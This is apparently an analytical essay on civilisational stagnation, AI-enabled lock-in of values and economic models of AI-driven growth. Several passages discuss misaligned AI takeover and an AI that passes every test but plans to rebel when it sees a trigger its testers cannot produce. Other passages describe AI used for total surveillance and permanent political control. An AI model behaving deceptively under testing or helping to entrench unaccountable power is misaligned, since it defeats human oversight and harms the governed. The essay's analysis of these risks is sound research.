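AI also limits how long stagnation would last, even if it comes too late to prevent it. For a stagnation to have a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, the chance that someone ends it, with AI or by other means, can't average more than about 2.3% per century. That is very low for a world that still has computers, universities and most of today's knowledge. A chance that low would make sense if human-level AI were nearly impossible to build, or if the knowledge behind it were lost. Otherwise Lifland's shorter estimate is more believable, and even 600 years may be too long.

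A shorter expected length doesn't reduce the danger in proportion, however. Shortening the long case in MacAskill's example from 10,000 years to 4,200 brings the average down to Lifland's 600. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, the chance of dying out during a stagnation is 26% either way, because extinction is almost certain in the long case. If the yearly risk is 0.01%, the chance falls from 8% to 5%. Lifland's factor of 1.5 for length is therefore about right at the lower risk, but it falls to about 1 at the higher risk, which shrinks the tenfold gap to sevenfold.

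### What a small chance of stagnation is worth

With a yearly risk of 0.01%, these figures imply a 2.8% chance that humanity dies out during a stagnation on MacAskill's estimates, and about 0.26% on Lifland's. Even the smaller figure is not negligible, since it falls within the 0.1% to 1% range that MacAskill gave for the risk that civilisation ends this century, excluding AI takeover. He also noted that the risk from stagnation is purely additional, because survivors would still face the dangers of whatever technology came next.

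Work against stagnation is useful mainly if AI doesn't arrive. Lifland put the chance of that at 20%, and thought growth would fade in 25% of those cases. Raising the chance of AI from 33% to 80% cuts the value of such work to about three tenths of what it was, and raising it to 95% cuts the value to about a thirteenth. Even reductions this large don't justify doing nothing, particularly if few people are working on the problem. Preparing for AI does little good if AI doesn't arrive this century, so a small effort against stagnation guards against having misjudged the technology.

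The case for starting work against stagnation now depends on how long that work takes to have an effect. Governments could wait until 2050 to raise research spending, when they would know more about whether AI would arrive. They can't delay decisions about population as easily, because a child born in 2050 won't be doing research until the late 2070s. But raising birth rates is slow and expensive. Lifland thought it was probably good on balance but gave it much less weight than MacAskill did.

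They disagreed more sharply about AI itself. MacAskill was unsure whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, partly because faster AI could help avert stagnation. Lifland thought it would be bad. He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 35%, more than a hundred times the 0.26% risk from stagnation. On those estimates, even a 1% relative increase in AI risk would outweigh the benefit of preventing stagnation entirely. MacAskill's uncertainty makes sense given his own estimates of 3% for a takeover and 2.8% for extinction during a stagnation, which are about the same size.

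## How AI could make values permanent (2021 to 2026)

MacAskill puts the odds of values lock-in at more than 10% this century and more than 80% eventually. He bases these odds on the claims that a civilisation's values could easily have turned out differently, that they get harder to change over time, and that AI could stop them from changing at all.

### Malleable at first, rigid later

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill judges a change by its significance (how good or bad its effects are), its persistence (how long they last) and its contingency (whether it would have happened anyway). He thinks a change in values can score highly on all three.

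MacAskill's main evidence for contingency is the abolition of slavery. According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), for most of the eighteenth century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all considered it unalterable. A small group of activists in London began campaigning against it in the late 1780s, and within a few years the movement had spread faster than anyone could have predicted. MacAskill also admires earlier eccentrics such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay, whom he calls a "moral entrepreneur" in a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*. If abolition depended on so few people, slavery might never have ended without them.

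In remarks quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, MacAskill says only that abolition was "at least arguably" contingent. A critical essay, *What We Owe the Past*, calls his understanding of history naive and disputes his account of abolition. Historians also give weight to economic change and revolts by enslaved people, and the more these mattered, the less abolition depended on a few campaigners.

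Abolition also fits poorly with the case for rigidity. Slavery had existed in much of the world for thousands of years, yet many governments outlawed it within a century.

MacAskill uses ancient China to illustrate rigidity. During the Hundred Schools of Thought, roughly the sixth to the third century BCE, Confucians, Legalists and other schools competed to shape Chinese culture, which could have taken many forms. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, changing it was still possible but much harder. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools, with many moral worldviews competing and no winner yet.

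Schliesser replies that MacAskill gives no way to measure how malleable a society is. The book itself describes the modern world as homogeneous, which does not suggest malleability. The period of the Hundred Schools is also called the Warring States period, and Schliesser thinks Chinese thought was so varied then partly because no empire controlled it. He would therefore look to political institutions to keep values diverse, while MacAskill focuses on technology as what locks them in. Writing, for example, let ideas last for thousands of years, but it also led to far more of them.

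This weakens the historical analogy, but it doesn't make lock-in less likely, because a world that already has much the same culture everywhere has fewer alternatives to suppress. The argument about AI can hold even if MacAskill is wrong about China, since it depends on what future technology could do.

### What used to end regimes

The physicist Jess Riedel collected the arguments for and against permanent values in *Value lock-in notes* (2021). A year later, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, made the most detailed case so far, and the research group Forethought released the full text as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and then make three claims:

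1. People could store very detailed descriptions of their values for as long as they liked without losing any information.
2. Enough investment could produce AI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values, competently and faithfully, until an outside force stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop.
3. Such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

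No regime has come close to this. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues therefore begin with why past regimes fell or changed their values, and ask which of those causes would still apply.

| Source of change | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders die | The economist Bryan Caplan blames succession for most ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace any that fail |
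| Outsiders intervene | Spanish conquistadors and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no outsiders |
| Technology favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A regime that controls most of the AI could survive new inventions, and inventions eventually run out |
| Supporters rebel | Soldiers join a coup, or decline to stop one | AI soldiers and police would share the regime's goals |

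Death may limit dictators' rule less than people tend to assume. Anders Sandberg estimated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. An immortal ruler would still need protection against those other threats.

### Storing values without errors

Writing preserves ideas, but not in enough detail to settle new questions. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about genetic engineering. With AGI, a government could store a mind that understood its values and could apply them to cases no one had foreseen. The mind might be a software copy of a human brain, or a new AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the government's founders.

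Stored data picks up random errors, and the simplest remedy is repetition. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check. The institution keeps three copies, and at every check it resets all three to match the majority. An error then gets through only if at least two copies flip:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, at least three have to flip to cause an error, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than with a single copy.

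Real hardware has an error rate far below 1%. In ordinary computer memory, roughly 1.5 bits in every 100 billion flip each day. At that rate, an unprotected one-petabyte archive (8 million billion bits) would pick up about 120,000 errors a day. With three copies of each bit and a daily check, about two million errors would get through in a billion years. With five copies, the chance of any error getting through in that time would be about 0.01%.

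These calculations assume that errors affect each copy independently, but an earthquake could destroy all the copies in one place, so the institution would also need archives in different places. If it had five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and replaced lost data within a day, the chance of losing all five at once at some point in a billion years would be about 0.04%. In total, this would take 25 times as much storage, which is a small amount for a few vital files but not for everything a civilisation produces.

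### Keeping the institution loyal

Error correction protects data, but an AI's values can change even when its memory has no errors. To be useful, an AI has to keep learning, and at least in people, learning sometimes changes what they care about. The concepts in its instructions may also stop fitting the world. For example, an AI instructed to protect democracy would need to decide who gets a vote once someone can make a million copies of a voter.

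Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences. The institution could start an untouched copy of the original AI whenever a hard question arose and tell it only what it needed to know. It could brief several copies in different ways and let them vote. It could also reset its working systems often and have fresh copies supervise any system that needed a longer memory.

Voting among copies of an AI works well against random drift, for the same reason that storing five copies of a bit is safer than storing one, but it can't correct a mistake that all the copies share. If one situation in a thousand involves a clever but mistaken argument that would persuade any copy, they will all vote the wrong way in that situation, however many there are. Critics raised this problem when the paper appeared, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every source of drift.

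Testing has a similar gap, because an AI might behave well in every simulation but plan to rebel when it sees something its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution could supervise the AI closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or inspect its internal computations for signs of such a plan. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually make its AI transparent enough to inspect in this way.

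All of this assumes that someone has solved the alignment problem of building AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. But lock-in requires solving only an easier version of that problem. The AI doesn't have to be smarter than people, and it can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban its competitors. It doesn't need exactly the right values either, since a founder might prefer an AI that mostly agreed with him to many generations of successors who might not. If nobody solves even this easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in control.

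An institution that still couldn't trust its AI could protect its values by keeping difficult questions from arising. It could forbid philosophy and, if necessary, halt all technical progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation.

Stagnation and lock-in can therefore occur together. Even if AI restarts growth, which is the usual reply to fears of stagnation, a government that used AI to preserve its values might have a good reason to stop growth again. This possibility adds to *r*, the chance of stagnation even if transformative AI comes first, and this stagnation could last far longer than one caused by a shortage of researchers.

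### What could still break it

An institution with loyal AI would not need its citizens' cooperation, so a strike could not bring it down. It would still have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power, or leaving to settle space out of its reach. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI to watch every person.

Renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, according to figures from Finnveden and colleagues. At that price, using AI to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, roughly seven times average world income, so no government could have watched everyone even if the software had existed. But the price of computation has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost of watching one person would fall a hundredfold, to below $900 a year,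 in 8 to 26 years. An economy in which machines did most of the work could easily afford that.

Toby Ord put the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the chance of at least one such disaster over a million years would be 63%. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation would be much hardier than a human one. Asteroids and supervolcanoes can kill people everywhere mainly because the dust blocks sunlight and crops fail, while machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

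Their main doubt about human enemies concerns computer security. A regime that runs everything on similar software might be vulnerable to a single attack that could not have worked in a more divided world. The other threats they name are alien civilisations, which we probably won't meet for billions of years, and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments justify at least a 20% chance that this is possible.

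### Possible, likely and bad

None of this shows that lock-in will happen. The 2022 paper is mostly about whether it is technically possible, and acknowledges that almost nobody might want an institution they could never change. A critic in the forum discussion of the paper added that showing lock-in is possible means little without knowing what would be lost to achieve it. Few people would choose to make a civilisation's values permanent if the only way to do so also destroyed 99% of what it could achieve.

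Someone might still try to make their values permanent, because AI could speed up political and technical change so much that leaders would need unusually stable institutions to survive the next few decades. They could start with institutions stable enough to last thirty years and make them more stable later, so they would not have to decide everything at once.

The cumulative chance of lock-in also grows over time, because a society that avoids it this century can still fall into it in the next, and lock-in can't be undone. Karnofsky made this point in 2021, in *Weak point in “most important century”*. It supports MacAskill's much higher figure for lock-in *eventually*, but it assumes that the yearly chance doesn't shrink towards zero, as it might if a society guards against lock-in.

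Not every lock-in is bad. Finnveden and colleagues say global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might adopt becomes much narrower and is very unlikely to widen again. A dictatorship would qualify, but so would a society that had debated its values for centuries and no longer expected to change its mind. A government could also make a few protections permanent, such as basic human rights, and let people vote on everything else.

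MacAskill wants to keep many values alive for now, as Schliesser acknowledges in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). But Schliesser objects that this is not the same as accepting that people will always disagree deeply about morality. He is also uneasy that a small movement has appointed itself humanity's legislator without anyone's consent. He has a point, since even deciding which values should stay open gives great power to whoever decides.

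### Would competition keep values changing?

Karnofsky wrote his post to point out a weakness in his own argument. He had claimed that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. He thought technology could remove most causes of change, including death, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and governments' inability to see what their citizens are doing. He was less sure it could remove competition, because even a government with total control at home can lose a war.

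He gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. A country that developed advanced AI a few months before its rivals might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and then dominate them. The major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

Even if competition continued, the future might be predictable. Hanson, who criticised Karnofsky's argument on his blog, expects competition to fill the world with beings who spend nearly all their time working. Their values would be as permanent as those imposed by a dictator, although nobody would have chosen them.

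This depends on some values making their holders better competitors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI might weaken the link between values and competitiveness, because an AI can fight for instrumental reasons. An AI that cared only about poetry could still build an excellent army if it knew it would otherwise lose its library. But it would have to put off most of the poetry until the fighting was over, and it might never write any if the fighting never ended.

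Karnofsky contrasts both outcomes with "true dynamism", in which the future remains open, perhaps because people deliberately keep it that way. He argues that this century would still matter a great deal, because it would have made that openness possible. He adds that most of his argument holds even without lock-in, since people alive today may have the last chance to influence the change from a world run by humans to one run by something else.

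Schliesser criticizes the same weak point for a different reason. The 2022 paper's third claim depends on most of the world's powers agreeing to set up a single institution, and he calls it utopian to expect anything so close to world peace, especially as climate change puts countries under stress. This is persuasive as a forecast of how governments will behave, but agreement is only one way to get a dominant institution. Schliesser also notes that MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values mostly came from conquest, and a country with a large enough lead in AI would not need anyone's agreement.

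Another sceptic, in a forum discussion of AI policy, doubts that any group could stay unchanged and powerful for very long. Institutions decay, and civilisation has never had much central control over its culture. Cultural and evolutionary pressures could change values even if AI did exactly what people wanted. The commenter thinks some forms of lock-in are likely, but not the extreme ones.

The usual reply is that people in past groups died and had to persuade the next generation, while digital minds could stay in office and be exact copies of one another. This is a better answer to the point about turnover than to the one about decay. Old institutions often fail because they keep the same rules when circumstances change, and perfect copies of the founders would be no better at noticing the change. To last, a locked-in regime would have to adapt its methods while keeping its aims, or stop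 the world around it from changing.

### How temporary power could become permanent

MacAskill returned to the subject in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought. He was responding to a more general objection, that nothing people do now will have lasting effects unless it prevents human extinction.

He first argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems, because others would probably take humanity's place. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that the region stays empty. Preventing extinction therefore mostly determines who lives here. If the replacements would be just as good as humanity, preventing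 extinction is worth about 75% less than if there were no replacements.

A takeover by AI fits the objection even less well, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Someone who thinks this would be a disaster must believe that some civilisations are better than others, and that people can tell which. MacAskill sees no good reason to trust that judgement about AI but refuse to compare, say, a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

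He then describes other ways values could persist. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with himself. A regime might not need surveillance, because it could design AI citizens, and perhaps children, who sincerely supported it. People might also learn to edit their own minds, and a zealot could make himself incapable of doubt. Ordinary people might face pressure to do the same, to prove that they would never hold an opinion their neighbours found repugnant.

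Space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent without anybody planning it. If defenders of a star system always have the advantage, whoever claims it first can keep it. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to every other galaxy within reach. Defenders have had the advantage before, as in the age of castles, but attackers always caught up. The advantage would become permanent only if defenders still held it when there was nothing left to invent.

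MacAskill also argues that a regime could become permanent even if it lacked the means at the start. Leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure themselves for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

However, longer and longer terms are not enough to make a regime permanent. Suppose a regime's first stage lasts ten years, each later stage is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% chance of failing in each. It has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or a little over 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fail eventually. If the chance of failure also halves at every stage, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. Its leaders therefore have to get better at removing threats faster than new ones appear. AI might help them do that, though no government has managed it so far.

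MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. In a simplified case where the future will be either good or bad, with an even chance of each, this means that the century's events move the chance of a good future from 50% to either 79% or 21%. That would make the century hugely important but still leave a lot undecided.

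But people can know that a decision matters without knowing which choice is better. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum response, calls his case for persistence surprisingly robust but says there is no evidence that anyone can predict which effects would improve the future. This goes a little too far, because MacAskill does give a reason to fear a global dictatorship in particular. He argues that people who seize that much power are more likely than average to be cruel, narcissistic and manipulative, and that nobody would be able to argue with them. The criticism is stronger for choices such as how to allocate distant stars, where almost nobody can say which rule would turn out better.

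### When chatbots narrow opinion

A milder kind of lock-in could happen without a dictator. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models and their users could lead each other into false beliefs. Models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and the next models learn from those people. When one repeats the other's views, the agreement can look like independent confirmation.

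In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI all try to estimate an unknown number. Users make their own noisy measurements and also consult the AI, which bases its estimate on what the users believe. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and users give the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights set to 0.1, a piece of evidence from one user reaches the AI at a tenth of its weight and returns to every user at a hundredth. The 100 echoes add up to exactly the weight of the original. If both weights rise to 0.11, the echo grows by 21% on each round trip. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the echo eventually outweighs it, and everyone becomes very confident of something false.

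Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so a small amount of trust may not be enough even with millions of users. If the AI gave all its users together only as much weight as one person, the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than they trusted themselves.

They also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on a contested question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an expert, who summarised the group's opinions and repeated them back to it. On all four questions, the group's opinions converged near one end of the range. This shows that the process can happen, but the design made that result likely, because the simulated people believed that the expert was a real one and never received any new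 evidence.

Their real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. If chatbots narrow opinion, variety should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

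Then they looked for a sudden change in the trend when an updated model replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates they could study. They also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for factors including who the users were and what language they wrote in. In that analysis, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety drops. An update might change what people use a chatbot for, and someone who asks about fewer topics hasn't necessarily changed any beliefs.

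Even if the effect is real, people could still escape it. In the mathematical model, if users' trust in the AI fell below the threshold, the old echoes would fade and new evidence would eventually prevail. Users might lose that trust after reading a newspaper, trying a rival chatbot or seeing a confident prediction fail. By contrast, the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could use armed AI systems to enforce its values even if every citizen had stopped believing in them.

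The milder process could still influence the permanent one. If chatbots made people's values more alike before someone built an AI-enforced constitution, fewer of today's values would have supporters left to argue for including them.

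## Would AI end the slowdown in time? (models and evidence of 2025 and 2026)

In 2022, MacAskill and Lifland assumed that AI would keep growth going. Later work has examined that assumption much more closely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI would probably produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), finds that growth may speed up so slowly that people would hardly notice for decades. But growth stays well above 0.5% throughout this century on both accounts.

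### Three centuries of progress in ten years

The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. This faster growth makes no visible difference while AI does only a tiny part of the work. Suppose AI does a thousandth as much research as people do, and its contribution multiplies by twenty every year. After one year it does 2% as much research as people, after two years 40%, and after three years eight times as much. Data on AI's effects could therefore show little until shortly before the effects became enormous.

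The estimate extrapolates from recent trends. Since 2010, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computation required for a given result to about a third each year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, informally estimates that improvements after training, such as better use of tools, are worth another factor of three. Multiplied together, these come to about fortyfold a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse state cautiously as more than thirtyfold. The 4.5-fold figure is quite uncertain, since the 90% range for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

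Their growth calculation uses a slower rate, with the effective number of researchers rising fivefold a year for a decade. Under the idea production function, technology after *t* years satisfies

A^β = 1 + β × g × (e^(λmt) − 1) ÷ (λm)

A starts at 1, *g* is its initial growth rate, and *m* is the growth rate of research effort, here ln 5 or about 1.61. With g = 1.25%, λ = 1 and β = 3.2, the steps are:

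1. Ten years of fivefold growth multiply research effort by 5^10, or about 9.8 million.
2. Dividing by 1.61 and multiplying by 3.2 × 0.0125 gives about 243,000.
3. The 3.2th root of 243,000 is about 48.

Technology therefore becomes roughly 50 times better in ten years, which would take over 300 years at 1.25% a year. With λ = ¾ and β = 2.4, it becomes 33 times better, or about 280 years' worth of progress. These results depend on research effort rising fivefold every year. If it rose only fivefold over the whole decade, technology would improve by 24%, or about 17 years' worth.

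A century of progress in a decade requires much less than this. Technology would have to improve by a factor of about three and a half, and research effort would only have to double every year. The conclusion could therefore hold even if AI's contribution grew far more slowly than current trends suggest.

However, the calculation treats AI systems as extra researchers who have everything they need. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that progress would speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. They also worry about how people would cope. If history ran ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and people would have to be similarly quick in making decisions that could fix values for a very long time.

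### How weak links limit output

A single number for technology hides the bottlenecks that Benjamin Jones warned about, where one essential task holds back the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti capture them by modelling each task separately. In simplified notation, their production function is

output = Z × (sum of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, αᵢ is the task's importance, and *Z* covers other sources of productivity. Either machines or people can do a task:

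Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one produces only finite output. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. At that value, in an economy with two equally important tasks, making one unlimited would raise output by only 35%, because the other would still limit output.

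More generally, if a group of tasks accounts for a share *s* of the economy's costs, making those tasks unlimited multiplies output by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Work that becomes unlimited | Gain if σ = 0.2 | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid labour (a third of the economy) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
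| Half of the economy | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use half of all paid labour to represent everything a remote worker could do at a computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a similar calculation from a later article by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

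The value of σ is crucial, but nobody has measured it directly. Studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly give elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which should overstate σ because they include firms' freedom to automate more tasks. Computers also provide some evidence that σ is low. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other things, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

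But σ describes how tasks combine, not how many of them machines will eventually do. Even a very low σ makes little difference once machines can do every task.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to ask how much past growth came from automation. They find that the moment of automation adds nothing. A firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so on that day it saves no money. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving much faster than people do. This gives

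TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate)

In US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Multiplying that gap by capital's average share of income, 35%, gives about 1.3 percentage points of growth a year. Adding baseline growth of about −0.1% a year brings the total to about 1.2% a year.

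They then imagine that machines kept improving but took over no new tasks after 1950. The work already done by machines would have become so cheap that almost no spending went to it, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower, at less than 0.2% a year instead of 1.2%.

The exact percentage deserves little trust. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57%. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' lead over people could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and the draft gives no figure for the loss in that case. In another draft, Jones and Tonetti found that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared. Markus'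 Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

Even the lower figures suggest that ordinary growth depends heavily on machines taking over new tasks. AI might therefore prevent stagnation without speeding up growth, by continuing a process that would otherwise run out of tasks to automate. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls this the pessimistic view, though it is pessimistic only compared with explosive growth. In this view, AI is the latest in a line of great inventions that kept growth at 2%.

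### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti look ahead with a model in which automation produces ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They take λ = 1 and β = 3 from Bloom and colleagues and run the model at two speeds.

In the slower simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the faster simulation, the whole economy improves the way the computer industry has, with machines improving 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

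These figures come from the March 2026 draft, which marks them as provisional, and they have since risen slightly. Jones's May slides show the slower simulation reaching 3.0% at its last marked point, up from 2.9%, and a critic citing a later version puts the faster one at 13% growth by 2040. The faster simulation begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, which didn't happen. If AI breaks with the past in 2030 instead of 2020, the explosion would presumably come around 2070 rather than 2060.

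Growth in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to a low rate that depends on how fast people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti assume that people now improve by 0.5% a year, but that improvement depends partly on new ideas, which would arrive more slowly by then. Their long-run formula gives growth of 0.2% a year in this case. AI could therefore be followed by stagnation, although in the slower simulation the difference doesn't appear for at least 75 years.

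#### What if the population doesn't grow?

Both simulations assume that the population grows by 1% a year forever, much faster than the United Nations expects. This matters most in the slower one. When the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, long-run growth is

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ (phi) measures how strongly new ideas lead to further growth. It is 0.95 in the slower simulation, so population growth of 1% eventually produces economic growth of 19% a year. Population growth of 0.4% produces 7.6%, and a constant population produces none. In the faster simulation Φ is about 2, and growth explodes even with a constant population.

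A constant population sounds as if it would bring stagnation back, but Φ is so close to 1 that growth would fade extremely slowly. A simplified equation that gives the same long-run result shows how slowly:

yearly change in growth = growth × (population growth − growth ÷ 19)

If economic growth starts at 2% a year and the population stays constant, growth takes about 2,850 years to fall to 0.5%. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, it takes about 250 years, and if it shrinks by 1% a year, about 130. In Jones's Empty Planet, the fall to 0.5% takes only 22 to 32 years when the population shrinks by 1% a year, but growth there starts at 1%.

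These dates are rough because the simplified equation leaves out short-term changes in automation. But even the slower simulation suggests that AI could keep growth above the stagnation line for the rest of this century while the population shrinks. That simulation doesn't assume that AI will automate tasks faster than earlier technology did.

### Are the weak links too strong?

The critics mostly think Jones and Tonetti underestimate AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes their timing. Jones and Tonetti list work they think people will probably still do for several decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects that, with general-purpose robots, AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks economic growth depends on. Growth would then reach at least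 30% by 2040. Some bottlenecks, such as energy, would remain, but few would involve human labour.

As Bayesian Investor acknowledges, this doesn't really dispute the model. The same equations should also produce very fast growth if human-level robots arrive in 2030. The disagreement is about robots, for which there is less evidence. Bayesian Investor relies partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. But those tasks are done on a computer, and a robot that rewires a house also has to cope with physical problems such as crumbling plaster. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after their early successes in a 2005 competition.

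Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies to an earlier draft and objects to the model's structure. In the model, a new idea improves machines across the board, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and it assumes research will keep getting harder at the historical rate.

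The difficulty of research could change the result a great deal. If AI lowered β from 3 to 2, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode even in the slower simulation. By the same simplified method, though, the explosion would still be about a century away.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. This seems less important, because the model's machines can already replace workers and grow in number. The effect of digital workers would depend on whether they were good at the tasks that remain.

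Aiming research at bottlenecks is probably the best of these suggestions. A bottleneck slows growth while it lasts, but people have a reason to remove it because whoever improves the task holding everything back can earn a fortune. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model something similar in *Data-Driven Automation*, where machines improve at a task as they collect data on it. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment flows towards those with the least data, and the economy can reach full automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

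Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and nobody has yet calibrated one with all these features to a century of data. Until someone does, the slower simulation is best read as a forecast of what happens if AI resembles earlier technology. It is probably too slow if AI can do most research.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Growth requires strengthening nearly every link in a chain, while someone who wants to do harm only has to break one, for example by hacking the financial system.

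A similar asymmetry may apply to lock-in. A government that wanted to make its values permanent would need AI for surveillance, policing and defence, but not for jobs such as running a kindergarten. It could therefore become very hard to remove while the economy was still growing at 2% a year. But robots good enough to replace soldiers may also arrive late, in which case weak links would hold back some of its plans as well.

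### How little AI has to add

AI would have to raise growth far less to prevent stagnation than to cause explosive growth. In Jones's decomposition of American growth, 0.3 percentage points a year remain once the temporary sources run out. To keep growth at 0.5%, AI would have to supply the other 0.2 points. Over a century, that would make people about 22% richer than they would be without it.

If the 19% gain from making half of all paid labour unlimited arrived gradually, it would supply the missing 0.2 points for almost ninety years, even though that gain is supposed to show how severely weak links limit AI. If population contributed only 0.15 points, as the United Nations projection implies, the gain would last about fifty years.

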